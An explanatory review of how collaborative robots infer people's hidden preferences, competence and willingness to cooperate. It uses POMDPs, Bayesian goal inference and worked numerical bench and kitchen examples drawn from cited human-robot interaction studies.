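# Planning safe robot behaviour when human preferences, competence and willingness to cooperate are uncertain

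## The planning problem: three things a robot cannot see in a person

Human-robot collaboration is the part of robotics in which robots share a task or a space with people, such as fitters in a workshop, pickers in a warehouse or the residents of a house. The robot has to plan, which means choosing its actions ahead of time by predicting their outcomes. Prediction is hard around people because the outcomes depend on what they do next. Cameras can track a person's hand, but no sensor measures intentions or mental state, as Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) point out in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*. The robot has to infer them from other data.

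Three hidden facts about the person matter most. Preferences are the goal the person wants to achieve and how they like the task done. Competence is the probability that an action the person attempts will succeed, which depends partly on what they can see or know. Willingness to cooperate is how far the person will accommodate the robot or stay committed to the shared task.

Suppose a person and a robot arm are assembling a product at a shared bench. The person fits several small parts but leaves a heavy one untouched. They may prefer to work in another order, they may be unable to lift the part, or they may be able but unwilling to lift it, perhaps because they think it is the robot's job. The arm's sensors register the same scene in each case, but the right response differs. If the person prefers another order, the arm should leave the heavy part alone and pass the piece they want next.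 If they cannot lift it, the arm should take the weight while they guide it into place. If they are unwilling, they will not help guide it either, so the arm should fit the part alone or leave the step for somebody else.

### Decisions when the state is hidden

The mathematics of choosing actions over time starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). On the bench, a state might list which parts are in place and where the rest lie. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces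 the weight of later rewards, so that with γ = 0.95 a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

In an MDP the robot always knows the state. That is near enough true of the parts on the bench and false of the person, since two benches with every part in the same place can have quite different people standing at them. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, therefore adds a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The robot keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

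b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the expected effects of the action. The factor O then gives more weight to the states that made the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the belief needs to be stored because it is a sufficient statistic, meaning that a full record of earlier actions and observations would add no information about the present state.

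### A model of how people choose

When the hidden fact concerns a person, most of the useful observations are things the person does, so the observation function needs a model of human choice. The usual one is the noisily rational model, or Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

The modelled probability that a person chooses action a is exp(β Q(a)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all available actions, where Q(a) is the total value to the person of doing a and then carrying on well. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) explain in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* that the choice is uniformly random at β = 0 and that the modelled person becomes perfectly rational as β goes to infinity. The person's hidden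 state affects the choice through Q. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the person's reward function a parameter θ for their internal state and uses each human action as evidence about θ.

The person at the bench can lift the heavy part or leave it. With β = 1, the probability of leaving it is 0.6 if leaving is worth 0.41 more to the person than lifting, 0.8 if it is worth 1.39 more, and 0.9 if it is worth 2.20 more. In this example, 0.6 represents a person with another order in mind, 0.8 an unwilling person, and 0.9 a person who cannot lift the part. All numbers in the example are illustrative. The robot starts with equal probabilities for the three cases, multiplies each by its likelihood and divides by the total.

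| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of leaving the part | Belief | Likelihood of trying and dropping it | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Inability | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Unwillingness | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The robot has learned very little from the untouched part, and modelling the person as more rational would not help. With β = 5 and the same values, the beliefs come to 0.31, 0.35 and 0.35, which are closer to equal than before. This is because leaving the part is the better choice under every explanation, and a more rational person is more likely to leave it. The robot can tell the explanations apart only if it sees behaviour that is likely under one and unlikely under the others.

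Suppose the small parts then run out, so the work cannot continue without the heavy one, and the person tries to lift it and drops it. The likelihood of this is the probability that the person tries multiplied by the probability that the attempt fails. A person who wants to help but cannot manage the weight might try two times in three and fail nine times in ten, which gives 0.6. The other two people are strong enough and fail perhaps one time in ten. If the one with another order in mind now tries half the time, and the unwilling one tries one time in five, their likelihoods are 0.05 and 0.02. The probability that the person is unable to lift the part rises to about 0.92. The choice model supplies the chance of trying, but the chance of failing has to come from a capability model, which estimates what this person can do.

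The result depends on accurate likelihoods, and β is easy to get wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that a robot grows more confident in its conclusions as the β it assumes rises, to the point where it may overfit to a person's mistakes. Suppose that an action is worth 1 more than its alternative under one explanation and 1 less under another. Seeing the action once shifts the odds between the explanations by a factor of about 3 at β = 1 and about 150 at β = 5. If the action was a slip of the hand, a robot that assumes β = 5 will need a lot of evidence to recover. The formula is best treated as a workable default. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants its practical appeal, but notes that other models of noisy choice are just as plausible and argues that inferring what people want will require richer accounts of their limits.

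### Why a best guess is not enough

Kaelbling and colleagues allow that acting on the most probable explanation in a belief may work in some cases, but not in general, and the bench example shows why. Suppose the right response scores 10 points, either wrong one loses 10, and asking the person loses 2 but always gets a true answer. After the untouched part, inability is the best guess at 0.39. Acting on it scores 0.39 × 10 − 0.61 × 10 on average, or about −2, whereas asking first scores 10 − 2 = 8. After the drop, inability is still the best guess, now at 0.92, and taking the weight at once scores about 8.4 on average, slightly more than asking. The best action changes even though the best guess stays the same, so a rule based only on the guess can't be right in both cases.

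A POMDP policy is for this reason a map from beliefs to actions. The value of a belief under the best policy satisfies

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. A question earns nothing in the first term. It pays in the second, because the sharper beliefs that follow are worth more. The equation has no special class of questions, and in general every action both changes the world and yields information. An arm that reaches slowly for the heavy part is getting on with the job, and it will also find out whether the person steps back or puts out a hand to stop it.

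Approximations that save computation can miss the value of gathering information. Lauri and colleagues describe one called QMDP, in which the robot plans as though all uncertainty will vanish after its next action. If a pause carries a 1-point penalty, the robot values a pause at 9 and a question at 8, so it pauses. If the person is also waiting, the robot learns nothing and pauses again.

### Solving the problem in reasonable time

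Exact solutions are practical only for small problems. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, as *Efficient Hierarchical Robot Motion Planning* (2018) notes, so they are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems familiar from scheduling and routing. An exact solver keeps a set of candidate plans, and each extra step of look-ahead can turn n candidates into up to |A| · n^|Ω|, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations. With three actions and two observations, 3 candidates can become 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million. Solvers can discard most of these, but Kaelbling and colleagues still found their own exact method impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, and Lauri and colleagues put the limit for exact methods at a few dozen states.

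One way to simplify planning is to treat the parts of a workbench that the robot can see, which is most of it, as known. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, Ong, Png and colleagues split the state into a visible part x and a hidden part y and keep a belief over y only, which gives a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP). Their example is an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations. A belief over the full state has 12,500 dimensions. If instruments give the depth and orientation, the planner can work in 125 separate spaces of 100 dimensions each.

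The benefit is even larger in the bench example. A real person can be both weak and reluctant, so a fuller model would replace the three rival explanations with a yes or no for each of the three hidden facts, giving eight combinations. Ten parts, each in one of three places, can be arranged in 59,049 ways, so the model would have 472,392 states. But the robot can see the arrangement, so its belief needs only eight entries, one for each combination of hidden facts.

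Other solvers plan only from the current belief and estimate the value of each action by simulating what might follow from sampled states. Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2017), in *How to be Helpful?*, used one for the closest published task to the bench example, in which a person and a two-armed Baxter robot build a small table with four legs and 16 screws. The builder did the screwing, while the robot fetched parts, cleared up and held pieces steady. The hidden fact was whether the builder wanted the robot to hold the pieces. Finishing the table earned 100 points, honouring the preference earned 10, and each hold lost 2. Mangin and colleagues deliberately gave the robot almost no information about the state of the work. They gave the builder a button for reporting a wrong action, so an unwanted hold could reveal the builder's preference much as a question would. They report that realistic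 tasks of this kind have thousands of states and tens of actions. Their model covers only one of the three hidden facts. It leaves out competence because they assume that the builder can make up for anything the robot fails to bring.

Solvers have become much faster since. The one in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) runs entirely on a graphics processor and is at least 20 times more efficient than the previous best parallel solver on large benchmark problems. Looking far ahead is still difficult. According to Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Think Fast and Far*, good solutions become hard to compute at about 15 steps of look-ahead. Their own solver handles up to 3,000 steps and 35-dimensional states by penalising departures from a reference policy, so its answer may differ from the true optimum. At a bench, the robot may only need to plan a few exchanges with the person before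 the next part goes on. The harder problem there is getting the model's probabilities right.

### Harm and delay

A wrong belief can waste time or cause injury, and a planner that scores both on one scale will accept a higher risk of injury if it saves enough time. Suppose the reward function counts an injury as −1,000, and a quicker motion gains 5 points while adding a 0.4 per cent chance of injury. The planner will choose the quicker motion, because the gain of 5 points exceeds the expected loss of 4. Fisac and colleagues treat injury and efficiency separately. They define a keep-out set, the combined positions of person and robot that the robot must avoid, and look for the most efficient path in distance and time among those whose probability of collision stays under a threshold. In their demonstration, with a small quadcopter flying around a walking person, the threshold was 1 per cent.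 They leave the figure to the designers of each system, and an arm carrying a heavy part would need a much stricter one. A threshold of zero could leave the robot hardly able to move, because a prediction may give some small probability to the person being in a great many places.

Mistakes about some of the hidden facts mainly cause delay, while others can cause injury. At the bench, a mistake about preferences mostly wastes time because the arm offers the wrong piece and the person waves it away. A mistake about competence can hurt someone. If the arm lets go of its share of the weight too early, the part falls, and the person cannot dodge an arm they cannot see behind the part. A mistake about willingness can waste minutes if the robot wrongly expects someone to share the work, or the robot may hit them if it wrongly expects them to step aside. Designers can guard against some of this harm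 with a safety filter, a component that checks each planned motion and overrides it if it could lead to harm, regardless of what the robot believes about the person.

### From moving obstacles to people with reasons

Designers of mobile robots long treated pedestrians as moving obstacles whose paths the robot should predict and avoid. In a crowd, this produces the "freezing robot problem", in which the robot finds no clear path. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) traces this to cautious predictions that together block every route. According to the earliest work on the problem, summarised in *Frozone* (2020), even a perfect forecast of every pedestrian leaves the robot stuck unless the planner also models how people and robots make room for each other. Khambhaita and Alami (2017), in *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity*,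 therefore compute the human and robot paths together in a single optimisation. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes freezing as an ongoing challenge.

Dragan saw the same failure in cars that plan only to stay out of other drivers' way and so never merge onto a highway. Her group first had the robot treat the person as a perfect collaborator who shared its reward function, and replan whenever the person did something else. In an online experiment, 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar, and the teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned than when it kept its original plan. A later model gave the person a separate reward function and predicted their best response to the robot. Both approaches required the robot to know the person's reward function in advance. A robot never knows this exactly, so the next step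 was to treat the function as hidden and infer it.

Care robots had already had to account for hidden differences between people. Pearl, an early robot assistant, used a POMDP to guide nursing home residents to their appointments and had to allow for how fast each of them could walk. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, extended the idea to assembly work. They grouped people into types by how they liked to do a job and treated a new worker's type as the hidden variable in a POMDP. In later models, the hidden variable was adaptability, the probability that a person switches to the strategy the robot is demonstrating.

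Some work on preventing injury keeps the older assumption that people will not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues plan this way, so the robot can benefit from a person's cooperation but does not depend on it. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) also deals with people who take no account of the robot, but does not treat them merely as obstacles. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update a belief from the person's movements and computes the probability of a collision over the steps ahead.

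## Inferring what the person wants from what they do

A robot can estimate a person's goal with the same Bayesian update used to weigh the three explanations for the untouched part. It needs a list of candidate goals, a model of how people pursue each one, and an observation, usually of hand movement. Each movement is evidence for the goals that make it likely. The robot could also ask the person, or act to prompt a revealing response, but watching requires nothing of the person.

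### From a moving hand to a belief

Suppose the person at the bench is about to reach for a tray of screws on the left or a tray of clips on the right. Each tray is 30 cm to the side of the hand and 40 cm ahead of it, so the hand is 50 cm from each. With no other information, the robot gives each tray a probability of 0.5.

The simplest model of how people pursue a goal is that they tend to move closer to it. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, write the update as

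P(g | h₀, …, hₖ₊₁) ∝ P(hₖ₊₁ | g, hₖ) · P(g | h₀, …, hₖ)

where g is a goal and hₖ is the person's position at step k. The likelihood P(hₖ₊₁ | g, hₖ) is proportional to exp(β V_g(hₖ₊₁)). This is the noisily rational model again, with a value V_g that rises as the person gets nearer to the goal.

Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, judge the whole path so far instead of the latest step:

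P(path | g) ≈ exp(−C(path) − C\*(here, g)) / exp(−C\*(start, g))

C(path) is the cost of the movement so far, and C\* is the cost of the most efficient movement between two points. The formula compares the movement the person is making with the most efficient one they could have made to the same goal.

Suppose the cost is 1 for every 10 cm. The hand first moves 20 cm straight ahead, which leaves it 36 cm from either tray, and the belief stays at 0.5. Then it turns right and travels 18 cm, which leaves it 18 cm from the clips and 46 cm from the screws. A trip to the clips would total 56 cm, a detour of 6 cm, while a trip to the screws would total 84 cm, a detour of 34 cm. The difference of 28 cm makes the clips about 16 times as likely as the screws, so the belief in the clips rises to 0.94. By then the hand has covered two thirds of the distance to the clips, and the robot has only about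 18 cm of hand movement left in which to do something useful.

### Acting on a guess or on the whole belief

Many systems predict the person's goal before acting, waiting until one goal is probable enough and then planning as though it were certain. Suppose the robot must take a part from one of three bins, and the person is about to reach into one of them. If both choose the same bin, the robot has to back off and loses 10 seconds.

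| Robot's choice | Time to reach it | Probability that the person is going there | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bin | 4 s | 0.46 | 8.6 s |
| Middle bin | 3 s | 0.44 | 7.4 s |
| Right bin | 5 s | 0.10 | 6.0 s |

The person's most likely goal is the left bin. A robot that treats this as certain will take the middle bin, the nearer of the other two, and will get in the person's way 44 per cent of the time. A robot that takes the probability of every goal into account will go to the right bin, which is further away but better on average. Requiring 50 per cent confidence before acting doesn't help, because the robot would stand still when it already has enough information to set off for the right bin.

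A wrong guess does less damage if the robot can abandon it quickly. In the online route-planning experiment mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues compared a robot with a fixed plan, a robot that replanned once the person had reached a task, and a predictive robot that inferred the person's next task from their movement and replanned at once. In data from 196 people, the predictive robot inferred the wrong goal 27 per cent of the time, but teams still finished each puzzle 0.47 seconds faster with it than with the robot that waited. It also went for the same task as the person less often, 8.6 per cent of the time against 14.6 per cent. A version that knew the person's choice saved 0.69 seconds, so imperfect inference captured much of the possible gain.

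Errors had minor consequences in that experiment. The robot was a picture on a screen that could change direction instantly, and the participants only clicked on tasks while the program drew their avatar's path. A real arm partway through a long reach would have more movement to reverse after an error.

### Hindsight optimisation

Planning over the whole belief means solving a POMDP, and for an arm that moves continuously an exact solution is out of the question. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, made it practical with hindsight optimisation, which is another name for the QMDP approximation described earlier. An exact planner looks for the single policy π with the lowest expected cost over all goals:

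V\*(b) = min_π Σ_g b(g) V_g^π

Here the policy may respond to whatever the robot observes along the way, but it can't depend on a goal the robot hasn't yet learned. Hindsight optimisation swaps the minimum and the sum. It finds the best policy for each goal separately, as if somebody were about to reveal the goal, and then averages the costs:

V_HS(b) = Σ_g b(g) min_π V_g^π

In the bin example, a robot told in advance where the person was going would need 3 seconds for the left or right bin and 4 seconds for the middle one, or about 3.4 seconds on average. Without that information, committing to the best single bin takes 6.0 seconds. The hindsight value, here 3.4 seconds, is never higher than the best average time possible without that information, because extra information can't make the best plan worse.

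The robot uses this optimistic figure only for what comes after its next movement. It scores each possible movement a by Σ_g b(g) Q_g(a), where Q_g(a) is the cost of making it and then following the best plan for goal g, and takes the movement with the lowest score. This replaces the hard problem with an easy one for each goal. Javdani and colleagues chose a cost that is constant far from a goal and shrinks close to it, so a formula gives the answer directly, and their robot could update its belief and its movement 50 times a second.

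The drawback is that the robot never acts in order to learn. This matters a great deal when the person is waiting for the robot, as in the earlier example where both paused, but much less when the person keeps moving and so keeps supplying evidence.

When a person and a robot both control the same arm, it is easy to make the mistake of updating the robot's belief from its own movements. If the robot moves the arm towards a cup and counts that movement as evidence that the person wants the cup, it will become more confident in its guess without any new evidence from the person. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the belief from the person's joystick commands alone.

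They tested the method with people who used a joystick to line up a robot arm's fork with one of three bites of food. The joystick moved the arm in only two of its six directions of motion at a time, so turning the fork to point downwards was slow. The belief-based robot could turn the fork down at once, because every bite required it. The rival method helped only once it had a confident prediction, so it gave no help 69 per cent of the time. Its help began after 29.4 seconds on average, whereas people using the belief-based method had finished aligning the fork in 18.5 seconds. The 22 participants whose data counted also preferred the belief-based method.

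In a simpler task, ten people used the two methods to grasp objects on a table. The belief-based method was again faster, but participants felt less in control with it and tended to prefer the other method, though this preference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own".

### Sharing a table with a robot

In the feeding study, the robot shared the person's goal. At a shared bench, a robot usually has its own work and needs to know the person's goal so that it can keep out of the way. Pellegrinelli and colleagues adapted the method to this case. A person and a two-armed robot called HERB faced each other across a table that held four gift boxes. The person tied a ribbon around each box and HERB stamped each one. Either could start with any box, but tying a bow was awkward while the robot's hand was in the way.

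Each of the 28 participants worked with three controllers. The simplest stamped the boxes in a random fixed order. The predict-then-act controller waited until one box was at least 50 per cent likely to be the person's goal, then chose a different box and did not check again until it had finished the stamp. The belief-based controller kept watching and could change course at any moment. The study counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's, even if they did not touch. The analysis excluded two participants who had not followed the instructions.

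| | Fixed order | Predict, then act | Whole belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision, out of 26 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Robot's working time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time until both had finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

The predict-then-act controller spent an average of 0.44 per cent of the trial time in collision, significantly more than the belief-based controller, which spent none. People stood idle for 0.46 seconds with the belief-based controller, significantly less than the 1.62 seconds with the fixed order, while predict-then-act did not significantly improve on the fixed order. Collisions lowered participants' ratings, but once the analysis accounted for them, participants rated the controllers about equally.

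The gain in idle time is only about a second, and the robot took longer to do its own work. Pellegrinelli and colleagues found no significant difference in total time between the two adaptive controllers, but when Javdani and colleagues reanalysed the experiment with a different statistical correction, the belief-based controller was significantly slower than both of the others. The other two also had a more optimised motion planner. Some of the belief-based controller's clean record may therefore come from moving slowly, and the experiment can't separate this from the benefit of planning over the whole belief.

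### Learning how different people like a job done

People's preferences include how a task is done as well as its goal. Two people sanding the same box, for example, may want it held at different angles. Learning each newcomer's preferences from scratch takes a lot of data. In the work on worker types mentioned earlier, *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) therefore assumed that a few types of people would cover most of the variety.

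The researchers began with demonstrations from 15 people, each a sequence of human actions alternating with the robot actions that the person wanted next. A clustering algorithm sorted the sequences into types, each with a table of the probabilities that one action follows another. It assigned each sequence to the table that made it most probable, recalculated the tables from the sequences assigned to them, and repeated this until no sequence changed type. Suppose that the box tilts after a leftward hand movement 80 per cent of the time for one type and 10 per cent for another. A new sequence in which this happens twice is then 64 times as probable under the first table. The researchers added types until another one made little difference to how tightly the sequences grouped, and ended up with four.

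The next step was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. For each type, the algorithm searched for rewards whose best policy would produce states with features similar to those in the demonstrations. The planner then treated the type as the hidden variable in a MOMDP. The box could be in 726 visible configurations, so with four types the model had 2,904 states, few enough for a standard approximate solver.

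In the experiment, an industrial robot held a box while a person mimed refinishing its surface from four different standing positions. People either told the robot by voice how to move the box, or worked with a robot that inferred their type using either the learned rewards or rewards written by hand by an expert. The analysis included 30 of the 36 participants. They agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it inferred their type than when they gave the commands. They also found the robot more responsive with the learned rewards than with the expert's. The expert had grouped people by their final position, while the algorithm had used the sequences of human and robot actions.

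Average times did not differ significantly, at 102.8 seconds with the learned model, 107.4 with voice commands and 111.4 with the expert's rewards. Times varied much less with the learned model than with voice commands, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds instead of 33, which would help anyone scheduling a production line. The faster method depended on where the person stood. At the far left, a few obvious commands put the box in the right place, and voice commands were significantly faster. At two of the other positions, people struggled to work out which commands they needed and the learned model was significantly faster, which suggests that inferring a preference saves time when the person would find it hard to express.

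### People who plan around the robot

The goal models described so far assume that people act as if the robot were not there. This assumption fails when a job needs both the person and the robot. Someone who needs help with a repair will walk to the broken machine only if they expect the robot to come, so their behaviour depends on the robot's plan, which also depends on their behaviour.

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) avoids this circularity by generating a human policy for each possible objective. The method first assumes that the person can control the robot and see everything it observes, which makes the joint task an ordinary POMDP with one decision-maker. Solving it gives a value Q for every pair of human and robot actions. Each pair then gets a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T corresponds to 1/β.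 The probability of a human action is the sum of the probabilities of all pairs that contain it.

At this point the method drops the assumption that the person controls the robot. The result for each objective is a finite-state controller, a kind of flow chart in which each node holds the probabilities of the person's next action and the arrows depend on what the person has just done and seen. The robot's POMDP treats the current node as part of the hidden state. Each node belongs to one objective, so the robot learns about the person's objective as it infers the current node. Solving this POMDP gives the best response to the mixture of human policies.

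The method needs no recordings of real people, but it makes a strong assumption about how they see the robot. The modelled person expects the robot to share their belief about the task and to pursue the same objective, with occasional lapses. They never doubt that the robot will help, and they have no reason to show it what they want. A person in an assistance game might do so, because they know that the robot does not know their reward function.

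The test was a small computer game on a grid of 12 cells. The person and the robot had to repair each of two broken devices together, and the person had to fetch a component first. The robot did not know which device the person preferred to repair first. With simulated people who often strayed from the best plan, the most robust robot finished the job 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for robots that had planned for just one exact human policy per objective.

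Ten real people then played the game with three versions of the robot. The version with T = 0, which makes no allowance for human mistakes, succeeded in 16 per cent of rounds, against 81 per cent for T = 0.3 and 75 per cent for T = 0.5. Players often forgot to fetch the component and had to go back for it. The T = 0 robot had no plan for that and got stuck. Much of the gain therefore came from allowing for mistakes, more than from allowing for two possible objectives. Even on such a small grid, the computation took 38 minutes for T = 0.3 and 108 minutes for T = 0.5.

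### When the goal changes midway

People also change their minds. A robot that assumes a fixed goal will be slow to notice, because it gives old actions as much weight as new ones. Suppose somebody in a kitchen has taken five actions, each four times as likely if they are making a smoothie as if they are making a parfait. The odds in favour of the smoothie are now 1,024 to 1, and it would take five equally strong actions in favour of the parfait to bring them back to even.

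One remedy is for the robot to assume a small chance at every step that the person has changed their goal. With a 5 per cent chance, the same five actions make the smoothie 98 per cent probable, and only two contrary actions then make the parfait more likely. The weakness is that old evidence loses weight even when it is still relevant. For example, a person who has switched to a parfait may well use the fruit they have already fetched.

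*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tries to keep the part of a person's action history that is still relevant after their goal changes. The robot has a bank of goals, each with many sequences of actions that would achieve it. It tracks several subsets of the person's past actions and checks whether each still fits some sequence in the bank. When none fits, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then discards past actions, starting with those that serve the fewest goals, until the remaining actions and the latest one fit a goal together. It plans for several possible histories at once and prefers to do the tasks that many goals share, leaving the person to do those that reveal more about their goal.

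The main test was a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes, which gave 870 pairs of first and second goals. Simulated cooks either kept to one recipe, switched once at a random moment, or switched once and made mistakes at 10 per cent of their steps. Ghose and colleagues compared their method with a Bayesian filter that allows for changes of goal but remembers only recent actions, and with two methods designed for fixed goals. When the cook switched recipes, the new method settled on the right goal sooner than the other three and wasted the fewest steps. When the cook kept to one recipe, it settled at about the same point as the Bayesian filter, around halfway through.

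They also ran one comparison on a physical robot, with a member of the research team as the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The new method detected the change when the cook put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, while the Bayesian filter did not detect it until the final step. This is a demonstration with one cooperative team member, and the simulated results rely on the simplifying assumptions that person and robot take turns, no action happens twice, and every goal is in the bank.

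### Shared first steps and missing goals

Every method of this kind is limited when different goals begin with the same actions. If chopping vegetables is equally likely for a salad and a stew, watching someone chop doesn't change the odds of either, whatever algorithm the robot uses. A robot that plans over its whole belief can still fetch the vegetables, because both dishes need them. Its choice is harder once the recipes diverge and it needs either a bowl or a pan. Some robots then steer the person towards an action that reveals the person's goal, as in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026).

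A goal missing from the list causes a different error, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals. Suppose the robot knows of two goals and the person is pursuing a third. Their next action has a likelihood of 0.02 under one listed goal and 0.002 under the other. Starting from even odds, the robot becomes 91 per cent sure of a goal the person doesn't have. The overall probability of the observation, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule, is only 0.011. A robot that monitors this number can tell that neither goal fits well, but not what the person is doing instead. The same problem affects the detection of changed goals, because the robot mistakes an unlisted goal for a change of mind and searches its bank for a goal that isn't there.

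Large language models can remove the need for a fixed list of goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe BALI, a system in which a language model proposes possible dishes from what the person has said and done, and adds or removes candidates during cooking. They tested it in 967 simulated cooking sessions of about 23 steps each. Without a list of recipes, a robot that used only the person's actions added 11.75 unnecessary steps per session. BALI, which also had a spoken preference such as "sweet" or "breakfast", added 4.90 without asking any questions.

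BALI named the right dish only slightly more often than the robot that used actions alone, 57.5 per cent of the time against 49.8 per cent. But the right dish was among BALI's top three guesses 98 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for the other robot. Many actions suit several dishes, so having the right dish in the top three may be nearly as useful as ranking it first.

Even so, giving BALI the full set of 30 recipes cut its unnecessary steps from 4.90 to 1.92. In three trials with a real robot arm and people from the research group, it took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, which is too slow for most shared work.

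### Expecting people to be too rational

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, cited earlier for its warning that too high a β makes a robot overconfident, also found in simulations that overestimating β damaged the inferred rewards more than underestimating it. If all reward functions are equally probable at the start and the person makes no mistakes, a robot that assumes a low β still identifies the right one. The results from the repair game fit this pattern. Assuming that players were perfect ruined the robot's performance, while assuming somewhat too much error lowered it by a few percentage points.

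A cautious β does not help if people err in a consistent direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a short-sighted person who heads for a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes the person's mistakes are random concludes that they value the two rewards about equally. In the simulations, using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than the irrationality itself. A robot that knew the person was short-sighted could allow for it.

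No robot will have an exact model of the person, but a close one may be enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that, under several simulated biases, a small error in the human model led to only a small error in the inferred rewards. The inferred rewards can still be badly wrong when a person can't do what they intend. Someone new to the controls of a robot arm may keep steering it towards the wrong object, and the robot will infer that they want that object. Lowering β only delays the wrong conclusion. To avoid it, the robot needs to estimate how well the person can steer.

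## Estimating what the person is able to do

A robot that assumes people can do whatever they choose will interpret every failure or avoided action as what the person wanted. Suppose the person at the bench passes over the heavy part three times. Someone who can lift it would pass over it 20 per cent of the time if they wanted to fit it next, and 90 per cent of the time if they wanted a different part. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person can lift the part would estimate only a 1 per cent chance that they want it next. If the robot instead allows a 30 per cent chance that the person can't lift it, and assumes that anyone who can't would pass over it 95 per cent of the time whatever they want, the estimate is about 26 per cent. That may be high enough to make an offer of help worthwhile.

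An estimate of competence also stays useful for longer than an estimate of preferences. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) point out that capabilities determine which actions are possible, while preferences help explain which of those a person chooses. A preference for fitting the small parts first may be irrelevant to the next product, but a bad shoulder affects every job that involves lifting.

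### Counting successes and failures

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, build competence, which they call capability, into a POMDP. The result is the TICC-POMDP, for Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration. Each action a has an outcome ã, either success or failure, and the transition function becomes

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã P(s′ | s, ã) · P(ã | a)

The first factor is the physics of the world, such as where the part ends up once a lift has succeeded or failed. The second is the capability of whoever is acting. Because the two are separate, the robot can apply what it knows about a person at a new bench, or work with a new person at the same bench, without relearning everything. The drawback is that the model assumes the chance of success depends only on the action, so it treats a person at full stretch as lifting as reliably as one standing square to the bench. Lee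 and colleagues make this assumption to keep the model simple, and a fuller version could drop it.

The robot does not know the person's success rates, so for each action it keeps a probability distribution over possible success rates (a Dirichlet distribution). It stores this as two counts, S for successes and F for failures, and estimates the success rate as S / (S + F). Both counts start at 1, which treats every success rate as equally likely (a uniform prior). If the person then lifts the heavy part once and drops it three times, the counts become 2 and 4, and the estimate is 2/6, or 1/3.

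The person succeeded in one of four attempts, but the prior pulls the estimate towards a half. The prior would hardly matter after 10 successes and 30 failures, when the estimate would be 11/42, or 0.26, but it has a large effect early on. A robot that starts with counts of 9 and 1, because most people can lift the part, would still estimate the success rate at 0.71 after the same four attempts.

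The robot also has to judge whether each attempt worked, and some failures are hard to see, such as a screw that looks tight but isn't. If a person succeeds 25 per cent of the time and the robot mistakes half of the failures for successes, its estimate of the person's success rate will settle at about 63 per cent, and more data will make it more confident in that wrong estimate.

The state in a TICC-POMDP has four parts: the visible world, the person's goal, the counts for the person's abilities, and a second set of counts for what the person believes about the robot's abilities. With each new job, the robot resets its estimate of the goal but keeps both sets of counts. It assumes the person learns about the robot's abilities the same way, by noting its successes and failures. The second set of counts matters because a person who overrates the robot may leave it jobs it can't do.

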